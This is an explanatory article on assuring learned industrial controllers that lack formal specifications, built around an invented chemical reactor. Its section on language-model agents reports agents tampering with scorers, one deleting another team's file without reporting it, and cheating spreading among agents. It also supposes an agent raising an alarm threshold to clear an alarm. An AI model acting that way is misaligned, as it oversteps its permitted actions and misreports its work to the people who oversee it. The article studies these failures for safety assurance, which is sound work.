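# Assuring learned control systems that have no formal specification, in industrial plants and infrastructure

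## What a specification does, and what a learned controller has in its place

Industrial plants run on control systems, computers that read temperatures, pressures and flows and adjust valves, pumps and heaters in response. Engineers have mostly written the rules these computers follow. A learned controller instead gets its rules from training, either on records of past operation or by trial and error, and its outputs then determine what the plant's equipment does. Training can produce rules that run a plant more cheaply or faster than hand-written ones. But it leaves the safety engineer without a specification, a precise statement of the behaviour required of a system, which engineers normally check the system against.

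A wrong action can kill people in a chemical plant, a nuclear reactor or a power grid, so somebody has to decide beforehand whether a controller may run. For conventional software, that decision rests largely on showing that the program matches its specification and that following the specification keeps the plant out of danger.

### An invented reactor

A small chemical reactor makes the problem concrete. The reactor is invented, and so are all its figures.

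An exothermic (heat-releasing) reaction warms a tank of liquid by 0 to 1 K in every ten-second step, depending on conditions that the controller does not choose. A learned controller sets the cooling, which lowers the temperature by 0 to 2 K per step. It can change that setting by at most 0.25 K per step. With T for temperature, h for heating and c for cooling, step k of the reactor's life is

T(k+1) = T(k) + h(k) − c(k), where 0 ≤ h ≤ 1, 0 ≤ c ≤ 2, and c changes by at most 0.25 per step.

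The operating limit is 365 K, about 92 °C. Runaway begins at 380 K, where the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling can remove it and the equation above no longer holds. Real reactors have such thresholds. A teaching module from the University of Michigan (2021) describes a reactor in which a side reaction, also exothermic, becomes significant only at high temperatures.

A safety trip is set between the two, at 370 K. It is a simple, separate system that shuts the plant down when a measurement passes a fixed limit. Trips and relief valves are both protection layers, which are independent means of stopping a fault from becoming an accident. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) calls the job of such equipment a safety function, and HSE's *Control systems* uses the term to include detecting the onset of a hazard and bringing the equipment to a safe state. Shutting down is not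 always simple, though. Margetts (1987) points out that in batch processes the right emergency procedure depends on the state of the process.

The developers trained the controller to maximise a reward, a number used as a proxy for what they want. Here, the reward is the value of the output minus the cost of energy.

### From hazard to code

If engineers wrote this controller by hand, they would start by working out what could go wrong. The US National Academies' study *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists the customary steps: analyse the hazards, assess their risks, develop mitigations, write safety requirements, design the system to meet them, then verify and validate it.

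In that chain, "requirement" and "specification" are easy to confuse. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) defines a requirement as a condition on the environment, which for a controller means the plant. A specification is narrower and gives a programmer enough information to build the machine without knowing anything more about the plant. *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) adds that domain properties connect the two. These are facts about the plant that hold whether or not anyone builds the machine.

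| Link | In the reactor | What an assessor can conclude if the link holds |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard to requirement | Runaway could burst the tank, so the temperature must never exceed 365 K | A plant that meets the requirement does not run away |
| Requirement to specification | At a reading of 362.5 K or more, raise the cooling by 0.25 K every step, up to 2 K. Domain properties: heating never exceeds 1 K per step, and the thermometer reads true | A machine that meets the specification keeps the plant within the requirement, as long as the domain properties hold |
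| Specification to code | A program reads the thermometer and moves the valve | The program does what the specification lays down, for every reading |

Verification covers the lower two rows. In Easterbrook's account, validation checks whether the engineers found all the relevant requirements and domain properties. Only the comparison of the program with the specification is wholly objective, and it is the part a computer could do. When all the links are in place, an assessor can trace any movement of the valve back through the program to a clause of the specification, and from there to a hazard. Goodloe notes in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* that once a specification lays down precisely what a system should do, engineers can also deduce what counts as undesired behaviour.

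Specifications, which learned controllers lack, were already a weak point of conventional control systems. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* reports that inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44% of the 34 control-system incidents HSE analysed, against 15% for design and implementation. The sample is small, and the analysis dates from 1995. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) repeats the analysis unchanged, though HSE regards its lessons as still valid.

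### Verification as a formula

Let C be the controller, M a plant model (a mathematical description of how the plant responds to actions and disturbances) and P a property. The claim that verification tries to establish is

C, M ⊨ P

which reads "C, running in M, satisfies P". It is true when P holds on every trajectory: from every permitted starting state, under every sequence of disturbances that M allows. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) uses nearly the same notation, with the letter E for the environment. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe the procedure as a machine with three inputs (system, environment model, property) and a yes or no as output, a "no" typically coming with a counterexample.

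For the reactor, P is "T(k) ≤ 365 for all k". According to *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, control engineers have long framed safety this way, by defining a set of safe states and showing that the system never leaves it.

The hand-written rule in the table is simple enough to verify on paper. If its threshold were 363 K, P could fail in three steps. From 362.9 K, with no cooling and maximum heating, the temperature would rise to 363.9 K, then to 364.65 K and 365.15 K as the cooling climbed to 0.25 and 0.5. With the actual threshold of 362.5 K, the worst start is just below the threshold with no cooling. One step of full heating brings the temperature to just under 363.5 K, and the next three add 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 K as the cooling increases, so the peak is just under 365 K. Every other case starts cooler or with more cooling, so P holds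 for any start below the threshold, whatever the controller does while the reading is under 362.5 K.

Those few lines of arithmetic cover infinitely many trajectories, while a thousand test runs cover only a thousand. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) draws the same contrast between testing, which evaluates a finite sample, and verification, which ends in a universal proof or a concrete counterexample. Such a proof needs an M that someone can reason about. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned parts, assumes only that engineers can run the environment model, not that they can look inside it, and aims for probabilistic guarantees.

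### When the property is missing, incomplete or wrong

A learned controller may have no P, which leaves the right-hand side of the formula blank and the proof tools with nothing to prove. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) states that most verification efforts need a specification, largely regardless of technique. The lack of one also makes testing harder, because a tester needs an oracle, a way to decide whether an observed output was right.

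Without a specification, engineers can still check a learned controller against a property that already exists. For neural networks this is usually local robustness, which means that a small change in the input changes the output only slightly or not at all. Goodloe thinks local robustness gets so much attention partly because so few other usable properties exist, and *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) notes that VNN-LIB, a format for stating properties of neural networks, developed around it. In the reactor it would prove very little, because a controller that responds smoothly to the thermometer can still let the tank exceed 365 K.

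More often P exists but has gaps. *Sciduction* (2012) describes even the specifications of ordinary hardware and software as "rarely complete and sometimes inconsistent". The reactor's P is a partial specification, which states precisely some things the system must always or never do but does not cover the rest. A controller that holds the cooling at 2 K forever satisfies P but makes no product.

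That gap costs only money. ioMosaic (2021), a process-safety firm, describes a worse one at a plant that had made hundreds of batches without trouble. Early in one batch the temperature rose to almost 50 °C, and the operators stopped the feed. They then cooled the batch too far, to 25 °C, and resumed feeding. By the end of the feed the available cooling could no longer control the temperature, and the reactor exploded. Its top landed about 150 metres away, but nobody was hurt. Such accidents usually happen because a cold batch reacts slowly, so unreacted feed builds up and later releases its heat all at once. A check for high temperature would still have passed when feeding resumed at 25 °C. Engineers could close the gap in P by setting a minimum temperature for feeding, or in M by tracking the unreacted feed. With that change to M, any attempt to prove the temperature limit would fail and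 reveal the danger. The invented reactor's M leaves out unreacted feed, so a proof based on it would miss this accident.

P can also be wrong. The standard case is a computer-controlled batch reactor in England, which the safety engineer Trevor Kletz wrote up in the early 1980s. Leveson and Stephanopoulos (2014) retell it in *A system-theoretic, control-inspired view and approach to process safety*. The specification required the computer to respond to any fault by sounding an alarm and leaving the controls where they were. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. Catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. It sounded the alarm and held the water at its low rate. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted, and the contents went into the atmosphere, although no component had failed.

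The code could have been proved to meet its specification. Brazendale and Lloyd, in *The Design and Validation of Software Used in Control Systems*, add that the plant's designers had carried out a formal hazard study, but that those involved did not understand what went on inside the computer. The programmers were unsure whether keeping the control variables "as they were" meant holding the valve positions or the temperatures that the valves control. Brazendale and Lloyd accept that writing requirements mathematically has benefits, but say that it does not reveal problems nobody foresaw.

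### When the plant model is wrong

If a richer feed can heat the tank by 1.5 K per step, the rule that starts cooling at 362.5 K lets the temperature rise from just under 362.5 K to a peak just under 367.75 K before the cooling catches up. The earlier proof contains no mistake, but its M did not include such a feed. The trip at 370 K still has room to act, which is the reason for having a layer that does not rely on the same M.

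Real plants do not always match their models. In *Beyond back-to-basics*, in Oil & Gas Journal, an engineer recalls a refinery tower in Texas City in 1975 that normally ran at 290 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure). Its relief valve should have opened at 320, and its design pressure was 360, but he found a gauge reading 450. A corrosion inhibitor had plugged both the relief valve and the tap through which the control system sensed the pressure. The inhibitor had invalidated two assumptions that any reasonable model of the tower would have included, that the sensor read correctly and that the valve would open on time.

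The standard remedy is to make M pessimistic, so that it allows more behaviour than the plant can produce. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for AI systems with quantitative guarantees, recommends this where feasible and defines every guarantee as relative to the model. Restoring the reactor's proof with heating of up to 1.5 K requires lowering the threshold from 362.5 to 359.75 K, so the plant loses some of its most productive range. Seshia and colleagues warn that for complicated environments such as city traffic, pessimistic models yield so many spurious counterexamples that verification becomes useless. This problem is much smaller for a tank with one temperature, and a refinery lies somewhere in between.

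### What developers have in place of a specification

The National Academies wrote in 2025 that "ML components are specified by their training data". These examples take the place of the written functional specification that a conventional component has. Nobody can collect an example of every combination of inputs, so the set is always incomplete. Safety then depends on a kind of smoothness, meaning that the response to an input between two training examples should lie between the responses to those examples.

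Much depends there on what "specified" means. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, had already argued that a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification. A specification constrains a possibly infinite set of cases, while a training set is finite, may not represent the inputs the system will meet, and tends to include few dangerous cases because those are rare. Training also cannot serve as verification, because the trained model fits its training set by construction. The two accounts agree on the facts. The Academies propose that engineers specify the data, including how much they need and along which dimensions it must vary. For the reactor, those dimensions would include feed composition and seasonal cooling-water temperature. This is worth doing, but it yields a property of the data and does not supply the P in the formula.

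What fills the gap in a plant depends on which part of the controller came from training.

**A policy trained by reinforcement learning.** The learner acts, receives a reward after each step, and adjusts to collect more. The result is a policy, a mapping from observed states to control actions. Its developers have a reward and a place to train the policy, usually a simulator. The reactor's reward, "output minus energy cost", ranks trajectories from better to worse and does not include the 365 K limit, whereas P sorts trajectories into allowed and forbidden. The developers could subtract a penalty for each step above 365 K, but if running hotter adds more reward than the penalty removes, the policy with the highest reward will still exceed the limit. A policy can also score well in ways its designers never intended. Seshia and colleagues describe the same mismatch between yes-or-no specifications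 and reward functions, and suggest specification languages that measure how well a trajectory meets a property.

The practice data has a gap near 380 K, where it is needed. The Academies describe a common two-phase method in which people operate the system by hand to record good trajectories, then early controllers collect more varied ones. No plant manager will let either run the plant that hot, so any training the policy has for those temperatures came from simulation.

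**A learned plant model inside a conventional optimiser.** At each step the optimiser tries sequences of cooling settings on the model, picks the cheapest one that keeps predicted temperatures under 365 K, applies its first setting, and then repeats the process. P is written into the optimiser as a constraint. M is learned, and in place of a specification it has a set of plant logs and a measured prediction error. The controller satisfies P in its own learned model almost by construction, so verifying it there tells an assessor little about the plant. If the model underestimates the heating by 0.2 K per step, a plan that should end at 364.5 K after ten steps would end at 366.5 K. Replanning from fresh measurements corrects some of that error, but the correction is limited because the valve can move only 0.25 K per step.

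*Synthesizing Behavioural Models of CPS Using Automata Learning and Statistical Machine Learning* (2026) describes a method that learns a state machine from recorded runs of a system and checks requirements on that machine. The learned machine may include behaviours that nobody observed, so the method goes back to the recorded runs when this could affect the result. This check guards against behaviour that the plant doesn't have, but it can't reveal plant behaviour that was never recorded, and missing that behaviour is the more dangerous error.

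Engineers can at least check a learned model against known physics. The study of lateral spreading (sideways ground movement in earthquakes) did this for learned predictors, using a solver to search for violations of each physical property by giving it the property's negation. For the reactor, one such property would be that more cooling never raises the predicted temperature.

A **language model that issues commands** is a network trained on vast amounts of text that receives the plant's readings and some instructions, and writes out a command such as a new cooling setting. The instructions may well include a sentence that reads like a specification, such as "keep the reactor below 365 K", but it is only another input, and nothing in the network's construction makes the output comply with it. The National Academies observe that the conditions under which the model behaves well are defined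 only implicitly, by the training data, and are especially hard to characterise from a safety perspective for models this broad. The same study judged it infeasible to scale existing verification methods far enough to give meaningful guarantees for such models. The command itself is easier to deal with, because a cooling setting is a number between 0 and 2 regardless of what produced it.

### The conflict with safety standards

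Salay and Czarnecki examined each requirement in the software part of ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, so the result matters beyond cars. They found that ISO 26262 assumes a component's safety requirements are completely specified. They then calculated what share of its recommended methods still apply when either the specification or an interpretable implementation is missing, weighting each method by the strength of the recommendation. With no specification but an implementation that people can interpret, 50% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods still apply. With a specification but an implementation that nobody can interpret, the figures are 26% for verification and 97% for testing. They give no score for a component that lacks both, such as a neural-network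 policy trained on reward alone.

They concluded that engineers should program any safety requirement they can specify completely, rather than train a system to meet it. For other safety requirements, engineers should write the strongest partial specification they can, along with requirements for the data.

How far this applies to plants is debatable. Salay and Czarnecki studied supervised learning, mostly for perception, and their central example is a pedestrian. No list of conditions captures what a pedestrian is, and defining one by legs, arms and torso leaves the same problem of defining those parts, a problem that temperature does not have. Goodloe similarly holds that engineers can write specifications for a learned version of a function they already know how to build conventionally, such as aircraft collision avoidance. Seshia and colleagues would, if necessary, leave the learned component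 unspecified and specify the whole system around it, which they expect to be easier in most cases.

For the reactor, "Shut down at 370 K" is a complete specification in Salay and Czarnecki's sense, because it gives exactly one correct output for every input, and it belongs in a programmed trip. "Never exceed 365 K" is partial, and it applies to the tank, the valve and the controller together. There is no written rule for how to trade output against energy at 350 K, which is the part the developers wanted training for.

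## How a controller that passes its tests can still act harmfully

Before a learned controller operates real equipment, its developers run it in a simulator, test it on old plant records, and compare its output and energy use with those of the existing system. It can do well on all of these tests and still overheat a reactor. Such failures have different causes, which an engineer would notice by different signs. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show several of these causes, mostly in buildings, where the worst outcome is a room that is too cold or too hot.

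### Controllers that agree on the data and differ elsewhere

Suppose the reaction can produce 1 K of heating per step but never produced more than 0.5 K while the developers collected their data. They train the controller twice, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the network's starting values. Both versions leave the cooling off below 355 K and add 0.1 K of cooling per step for each kelvin above that. With 0.5 K of heating per step, the temperature settles at 360 K, so the data contain no higher temperatures.

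The two versions differ above 360 K. One, Rising, keeps increasing the cooling along the same line. The other, Flat, holds it at 0.5 K per step however hot the reactor gets. No test drawn from the data can distinguish them. If the heating reaches 0.7 K per step, the reactor settles at 362 K under Rising, and even full heating would only bring it up to 365 K. Under Flat, it gains 0.2 K per step, passes the operating limit after about four minutes and reaches the trip temperature about four minutes later.

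D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its usual name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified when it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. They retrained models for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, varying details such as the random seed, and stress-tested them outside the training conditions. In every application, models with equal scores on held-out data performed differently on the stress tests. Misleading data alone doesn't explain these differences, because it should have given all the models the same defect.

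Learned controllers show the same spread. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers for a heat pump in a simulated house in Brussels. The reward subtracted the energy used and a weighted penalty for temperatures outside the comfort range. With the largest weight in their main comparison, five training runs of one algorithm used almost the same energy, averaging 2.11 kWh per square metre with a standard deviation of 0.03 (about 1% of the mean). Their comfort violations averaged 13.06 kelvin-hours with a standard deviation of 5.86 (45% of the mean), where one kelvin-hour is one degree outside the range for one hour. An owner who looked only at the energy bill could not have told the runs apart, although their rewards differed because violations lower the reward.

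*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes robot policies for putting a peg in a hole. Training with some random seeds produced a policy that turned the peg by dropping it above the hole and catching it again, which worked in simulation but was prone to fail on hardware. The researchers therefore trained several policies, added noise to the policies' actions and kept the one that succeeded most often. Success under noise correlated well with success on the real robot.

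Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also tried to make separate training runs produce policies that behave alike. They train two estimates of each action's value side by side and make the policy more random wherever the estimates disagree, which stops runs from settling on different behaviors. Across 18 simulated control tasks, this cut the divergence between runs by up to two orders of magnitude and the variance in reward by around half. But their measure of agreement covers only the states that the trained policies visit, so Flat and Rising would score as perfectly consistent until the heating rose.

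An engineer can look for this problem before start-up by training five or ten versions and giving them all the same invented states, such as 363 K with full heating. If their cooling settings differ widely, the data did not determine how the controller should act there. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the versions can all share a mistake or agree for different reasons. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained policies to imitate the same expert data. They then used a model checker, a program that works through every state a system can reach, to find policies that behaved identically. Some of these still relied on different inputs. In the reactor, one version might rely on the thermometer and another on the temperature of the cooling water leaving the jacket, and these two readings move together only while the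 jacket is clean.

### A reward with something missing

The reactor's reward depends on output and energy but not on the 365 K limit. Suppose each extra kelvin adds 1% to the output, and a trip loses a day's production. Training then favours the hottest temperature that avoids a trip, just under 370 K.

Suppose the controller settles at 369 K, with heating and cooling both at 0.25 K per step. If the heating jumps to 1 K per step, the temperature rises to 369.75 K and then 370.25 K, and the reactor trips. From 363 K, the same jump would have peaked at 364.5 K. The controller has given up the safety margin for about 6% more output, which every production report will show as an improvement.

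The controller can cause harm by making the reactor need the trip more often. If the trip's probability of failure on demand (the chance that it fails when needed) is 1% and the reactor needs it once in ten years, the reactor will overheat without a working trip about once in 1,000 years. If the new way of running the reactor makes the trip necessary once a year, that rises to about once in 100 years, and a month of tests would not reveal the increase.

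Machine-learning researchers call it reward hacking when a controller finds an effective but unintended way to collect reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a catalogue of cases, separates flawed rewards from flawed training environments, where the reward may be sensible but the simulator has a glitch the controller can exploit. Building control has examples of both.

In the house Liebeskind and colleagues studied, a low weight on comfort made it optimal not to heat at all. Comfort violations then totalled 2,390 kelvin-hours per two-week test, equivalent to being 7 K outside the range day and night. A conventional optimiser given the same objective, a fitted model of the house and perfect forecasts also left the heating off until the weight rose above about 0.07. The problem was therefore not specific to the learned controllers, which started heating at lower weights. Liebeskind and colleagues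 cite a review of 79 studies of learned heating and cooling control that found 68 reward structures whose weights were chosen by trial.

*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in designing a controller for the chilled-water valves in hotels. A bonus for using less energy than a target would have rewarded the controller for keeping a valve closed while the rooms overheated, so the team set the bonus to zero. The training environment was also flawed. The team had no physics simulator, so they first trained the controller on a model that looked up similar moments in the building's records. Opening a chilled-water valve should raise energy use, but on 26 of 45 units the model predicted that it would fall. Such errors can arise in records of a controlled plant because the existing controller opens the valve when the room is hot, and a model can treat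 that response as the cause. In the reactor's logs, heavy cooling likewise coincides with high temperatures. The team corrected the sign and later stopped using the model.

A reward can also leave out whole periods. In the simulated building of *Quantifying the Energy Floor* (2026), the comfort term is zero whenever the zones are unoccupied, whatever their temperature. The baseline controller achieved "zero comfort violations", but the measure could not have recorded one at night. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) describes a reward for a chemical reactor with a penalty of 1,000 if the temperature drops below −50 °C, "representing a thermal runaway condition". Runaway is overheating, so this may be an error in the paper. If the code matches the text, the penalty applies when the reactor is too cold, and only the ordinary terms for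 staying near the target discourage overheating.

The choice of reward function does not always matter this much. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared several reward functions for a controller that reconfigures a small simulated grid, and found minimal differences in final performance. This is probably because an episode there ends when the grid fails, so the controller earns more reward by surviving longer under almost any reward function. By contrast, the reactor controller earns reward for running between 365 K and 370 K, where running is forbidden.

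Turning the missing term into a constraint helps, but does not guarantee that the controller will always satisfy it. Liebeskind and colleagues also trained controllers whose penalty weight rose automatically for as long as violations continued. The weight reached its ceiling of 100 in all ten runs, and the two algorithms still had violations of 7.49 and 12.65 kelvin-hours. Some of these were unavoidable because a test could begin outside the comfort range. The simple controller supplied with the benchmark, which had no forecasts, had much larger violations, at 59.06 kelvin-hours. The constraint method limits violations only on average. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) calls this statistical safety and contrasts it with hard safety, which holds at every time step. Process plants typically need hard safety, both during training and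 afterwards.

When the reward improves while some quantity outside it gets worse, that is a sign that the reward is missing a term. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises engineers to log the real measures of a task separately from the reward. For the reactor, those would be the time spent above 365 K, how close it came to a trip, and the number of trips. A histogram showing temperatures clustered close to 370 K would make the problem easy to see.

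### A plant that drifts away from its training data

Rising, the better of the two controllers, kept the reactor at or below 365 K even with full heating. If deposits build up in the cooling jacket until it delivers only 80% of its setting, the temperature under Rising climbs to 367.5 K at full heating before the cooling balances it. Even with a clean jacket, a richer feed that heats the tank by 1.5 K per step would raise the temperature to the trip point of 370 K.

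The hand-written rule also fails when the jacket fouls. Starting from 362.5 K with no cooling, the temperature now peaks at 365.5 K instead of 365 K. But an engineer can redo the arithmetic, lower the threshold to 362 K and restore the proof the same afternoon. Engineers can rarely fix a trained network by changing one number. The heat-pump controllers performed 72,704 multiplications to choose each setting, and retraining a network on data from a fouled jacket could produce another controller like Flat.

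A failed thermometer has a faster effect. If it sticks at 355 K, Rising switches the cooling off, and full heating takes the tank from 355 K to 365 K in 100 seconds. If the trip has its own thermometer, it stops the rise 50 seconds later. If it shares the stuck one, the tank goes from 355 K to 380 K in just over four minutes.

Ali and colleagues' hotel controller is a rare example of shift observed outside a simulator. From 19 September 2026 it ran in shadow on 104 units, logging its commands without sending them to the valves. In the training data, the fans of the fan-coil units (the small units in individual rooms) had always been on, but in live operation they were off in 23% of cycles. The controller had not trained on this type of unit, and its valve commands for them swung between extremes. The building's energy reading was also missing, pending a meter repair. These were ordinary conditions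 in a working hotel, but the exported data did not contain them. Because the trial ran in shadow, it could not show how the commands would have affected the rooms.

The same system includes a temperature forecaster that rejects readings outside a physical range, to keep a broken sensor from corrupting its continued training. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong reading inside the range gets through. Three spikes within the range, of 3.3 to 5.1 °C, disturbed the forecasts for one to nine five-minute cycles. A thermometer that always reads 3 K low is harder to detect than a spike. With Rising, this error would let the reactor settle 3 K hotter, at 368 K under full heating, while the control room display showed a steady 365 K.

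Engineers can watch for signs of each of these changes during operation, provided they recorded how the plant behaved when the controller was new. With a fouled jacket, the controller sets 25% more cooling than it used to for the same feed. A stuck thermometer gives a constant reading without the usual small fluctuations, and a drifting one gives a different reading from the thermometer next to it.

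### Safe actions that combine badly

Suppose a second reactor draws on the same cooling-water main, which can remove 1.6 K per step from the two tanks together. Each reactor needs at most 1 K of cooling per step to balance full heating, so each controller passes every test when tested alone. When both reactors are at full heating, each gets 0.8 K of cooling and warms by 0.2 K per step. This may happen often, because both controllers' rewards include the cost of energy and so both will favour the hours when electricity is cheap.

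A learned controller can also make maintenance more dangerous, even when technicians follow their usual procedure correctly. Technicians routinely bypass a trip for an hour to calibrate its sensor. The reactor used to run at 360 K, which is 20 K below the temperature at which runaway begins. If a learned controller now holds it at 369 K, the margin during the bypass is only 11 K.

Safety engineers have known about this kind of accident for decades. *Safety*, a chapter from a textbook on machine learning in software products, lists unexpected interactions between components, wrong assumptions, and use beyond the specified conditions as reasons a system built from reliable components can still be unsafe. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that, for the same reason, tests of a model alone, such as measuring its benchmark scores or its resistance to altered inputs,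 are necessary but cannot establish safety.

The building experiments provide little evidence about this. Liebeskind and colleagues controlled one heat pump in one zone, and the hotel controller never moved a valve. Before operation, tests by Ali and colleagues did catch a mismatch between pieces of software, in which 78 of 104 units reported that the controller was active while the interface kept its commands empty. *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a design in which more such mismatches could arise. A learned policy adjusts the thermostat setting within a safe range, and an existing conventional loop runs the heating. This keeps the learned policy from controlling the equipment directly, but if the policy changes the target faster than the conventional loop can follow, the temperature may start to swing, even if every target is acceptable.

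An engineer would look in the plant's records for two signals that have begun to rise and fall together, alarms that cluster when a particular pair of loops is active, or operators overriding the controller more often than before. Testing the controller in isolation, however thoroughly, will not reveal these signs.

### Language-model agents

An agent built on a language model can fail in all these ways, and also in ways that a numerical policy cannot. For example, an agent told to clear a high-temperature alarm might be able to do so by raising the alarm threshold, if it has access to the control system's files. A policy whose only output is a cooling setting cannot change its alarm limits.

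In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat in ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which runs 20 models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.

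| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

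The uncertainty is large. For Claude Opus 5.5 the interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

These rates can't be used as estimates for plants. The scenarios don't involve plant control, the rates depend on which 25 scenarios Gray Swan chose, and a share of runs is not a rate per hour of operation. If the 0.8% rate did apply, an agent that received a new task every hour would cheat about 70 times a year, though most of those cheats might be harmless. The rates also have no bearing on a network that maps temperatures to valve settings.

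The type of failure does carry over to a plant. In one scenario that Faisal describes, an agent had to free space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A controller managing shared cooling water would have a similar shortcut available. A model that takes shortcuts in half of its office tasks seems unlikely to stop when the task concerns a reactor. A low rate is much weaker evidence of how a model would behave in a plant, because a plant offers shortcuts that no scenario contained. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

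Testing agents one at a time may also understate how often they cheat in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the record showed that the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, and 34% still did when it showed that an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. A plant that assigned one agent to each unit and let the agents read each other's logs would create similar conditions.

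### Does conventional software do any better?

Software can meet its specification and still cause an accident. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. The crew had added speed and banked slightly to allow for a reported crosswind, but by touchdown the wind had become a tailwind. The right main wheels touched down about nine seconds before the left ones. The aircraft's software allowed reverse thrust only when both main landing-gear legs carried weight. It raised the spoilers, the panels that press the aircraft onto the runway, only when both legs carried weight or the wheels were spinning fast enough. The wheels spun too slowly on the wet runway, so both were delayed. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway into an embankment, and two of the 70 people on board died.

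The rule had a good purpose, since reverse thrust in flight can destroy an aircraft. The software followed it correctly. Poland's investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions, but they also listed the design of the braking logic among the contributing causes.

Inadequate specification, the problem at Warsaw, was also the most common cause in HSE's analysis of control-system incidents, accounting for 44% of them. Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory studied 387 software errors found in testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. She reported in 1993 that the safety-related ones arose mostly from wrong or missing requirements and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system. Both studies suggest that requirements errors are a major source of problems, but saying they "dominate" slightly overstates the evidence, because HSE's figure is less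 than half and Lutz's errors were found before launch rather than in accidents.

Given this objection, an assessor should regret losing a document that people can read and dispute more than losing a proof that code matches its specification. Such a proof could have prevented at most the 15% of HSE's incidents that came from design and implementation. After Warsaw, engineers could point to the condition about both landing-gear legs, ask whether it was too strict and change it. With Flat, an investigator could establish that the cooling stayed at 0.5 K, but would find no decision behind it to correct. Training moves requirements errors into the reward and the choice of data, where fewer people look for them.

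A system's good record in one setting is not sufficient evidence that it will be safe in another. Kroll and colleagues recount that Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's good record on a military tanker was sufficient evidence for the 737 MAX 8. The system differed in important ways on the new aircraft, Boeing did not tell pilots about the differences, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

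### Do human operators have a specification?

Plants let people run reactors although no document sets out what a human operator will do in every plant state. The usual reply is that there are other assurances about operators. In the United States, a nuclear reactor operator must pass a written examination and an operating test to get a federal licence, then keep requalifying, with an operating test every year. Written procedures cover start-up, shutdown and the emergencies that designers foresaw. Psychologists and engineers have also spent decades studying how people skip steps, misread similar displays and cling to an early diagnosis. In 1983 Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann published a handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that gives estimated error rates for operators' tasks, and designers can add a checklist or a second person where the rates are too high.

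The point about procedures is weaker than it looks, because a learned controller can work within procedures too. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (Brandner and Lucia, 2025) notes that many chemical processes run on human-written recipes combined with simple controllers. It uses learning only to tune the numbers in the recipe, so an engineer can still read what the controller will do.

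Licensing operators and giving them procedures also helps little when events differ from what the procedures cover. In the batch explosion that ioMosaic describes, the operators' response to a high temperature created the conditions for the accident. At Three Mile Island in 1979, licensed operators cut back the emergency cooling because their instruments and training led them to believe that the reactor had too much water, when it was actually losing water.

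The strongest part of the reply is that people fail in known ways. An examiner who watches a candidate handle a dozen simulated faults can infer a good deal about how they would handle another, because a person who has learned to cool an overheating tank does not stop cooling it at 360 K for no reason. Flat does stop there, and nobody has a handbook of error rates for networks like it. People also differ, so the next shift may notice what the last one missed, whereas a network installed in twenty reactors has the same gap in all of them.

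Copying also has advantages. A network doesn't get tired, so an examiner can spend ten million simulated hours testing the same network that will run the plant, far more than any human candidate could complete. That testing would distinguish Flat from Rising only if someone had thought to set the heating above 0.5 K.

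## What learned controllers do in working plants today

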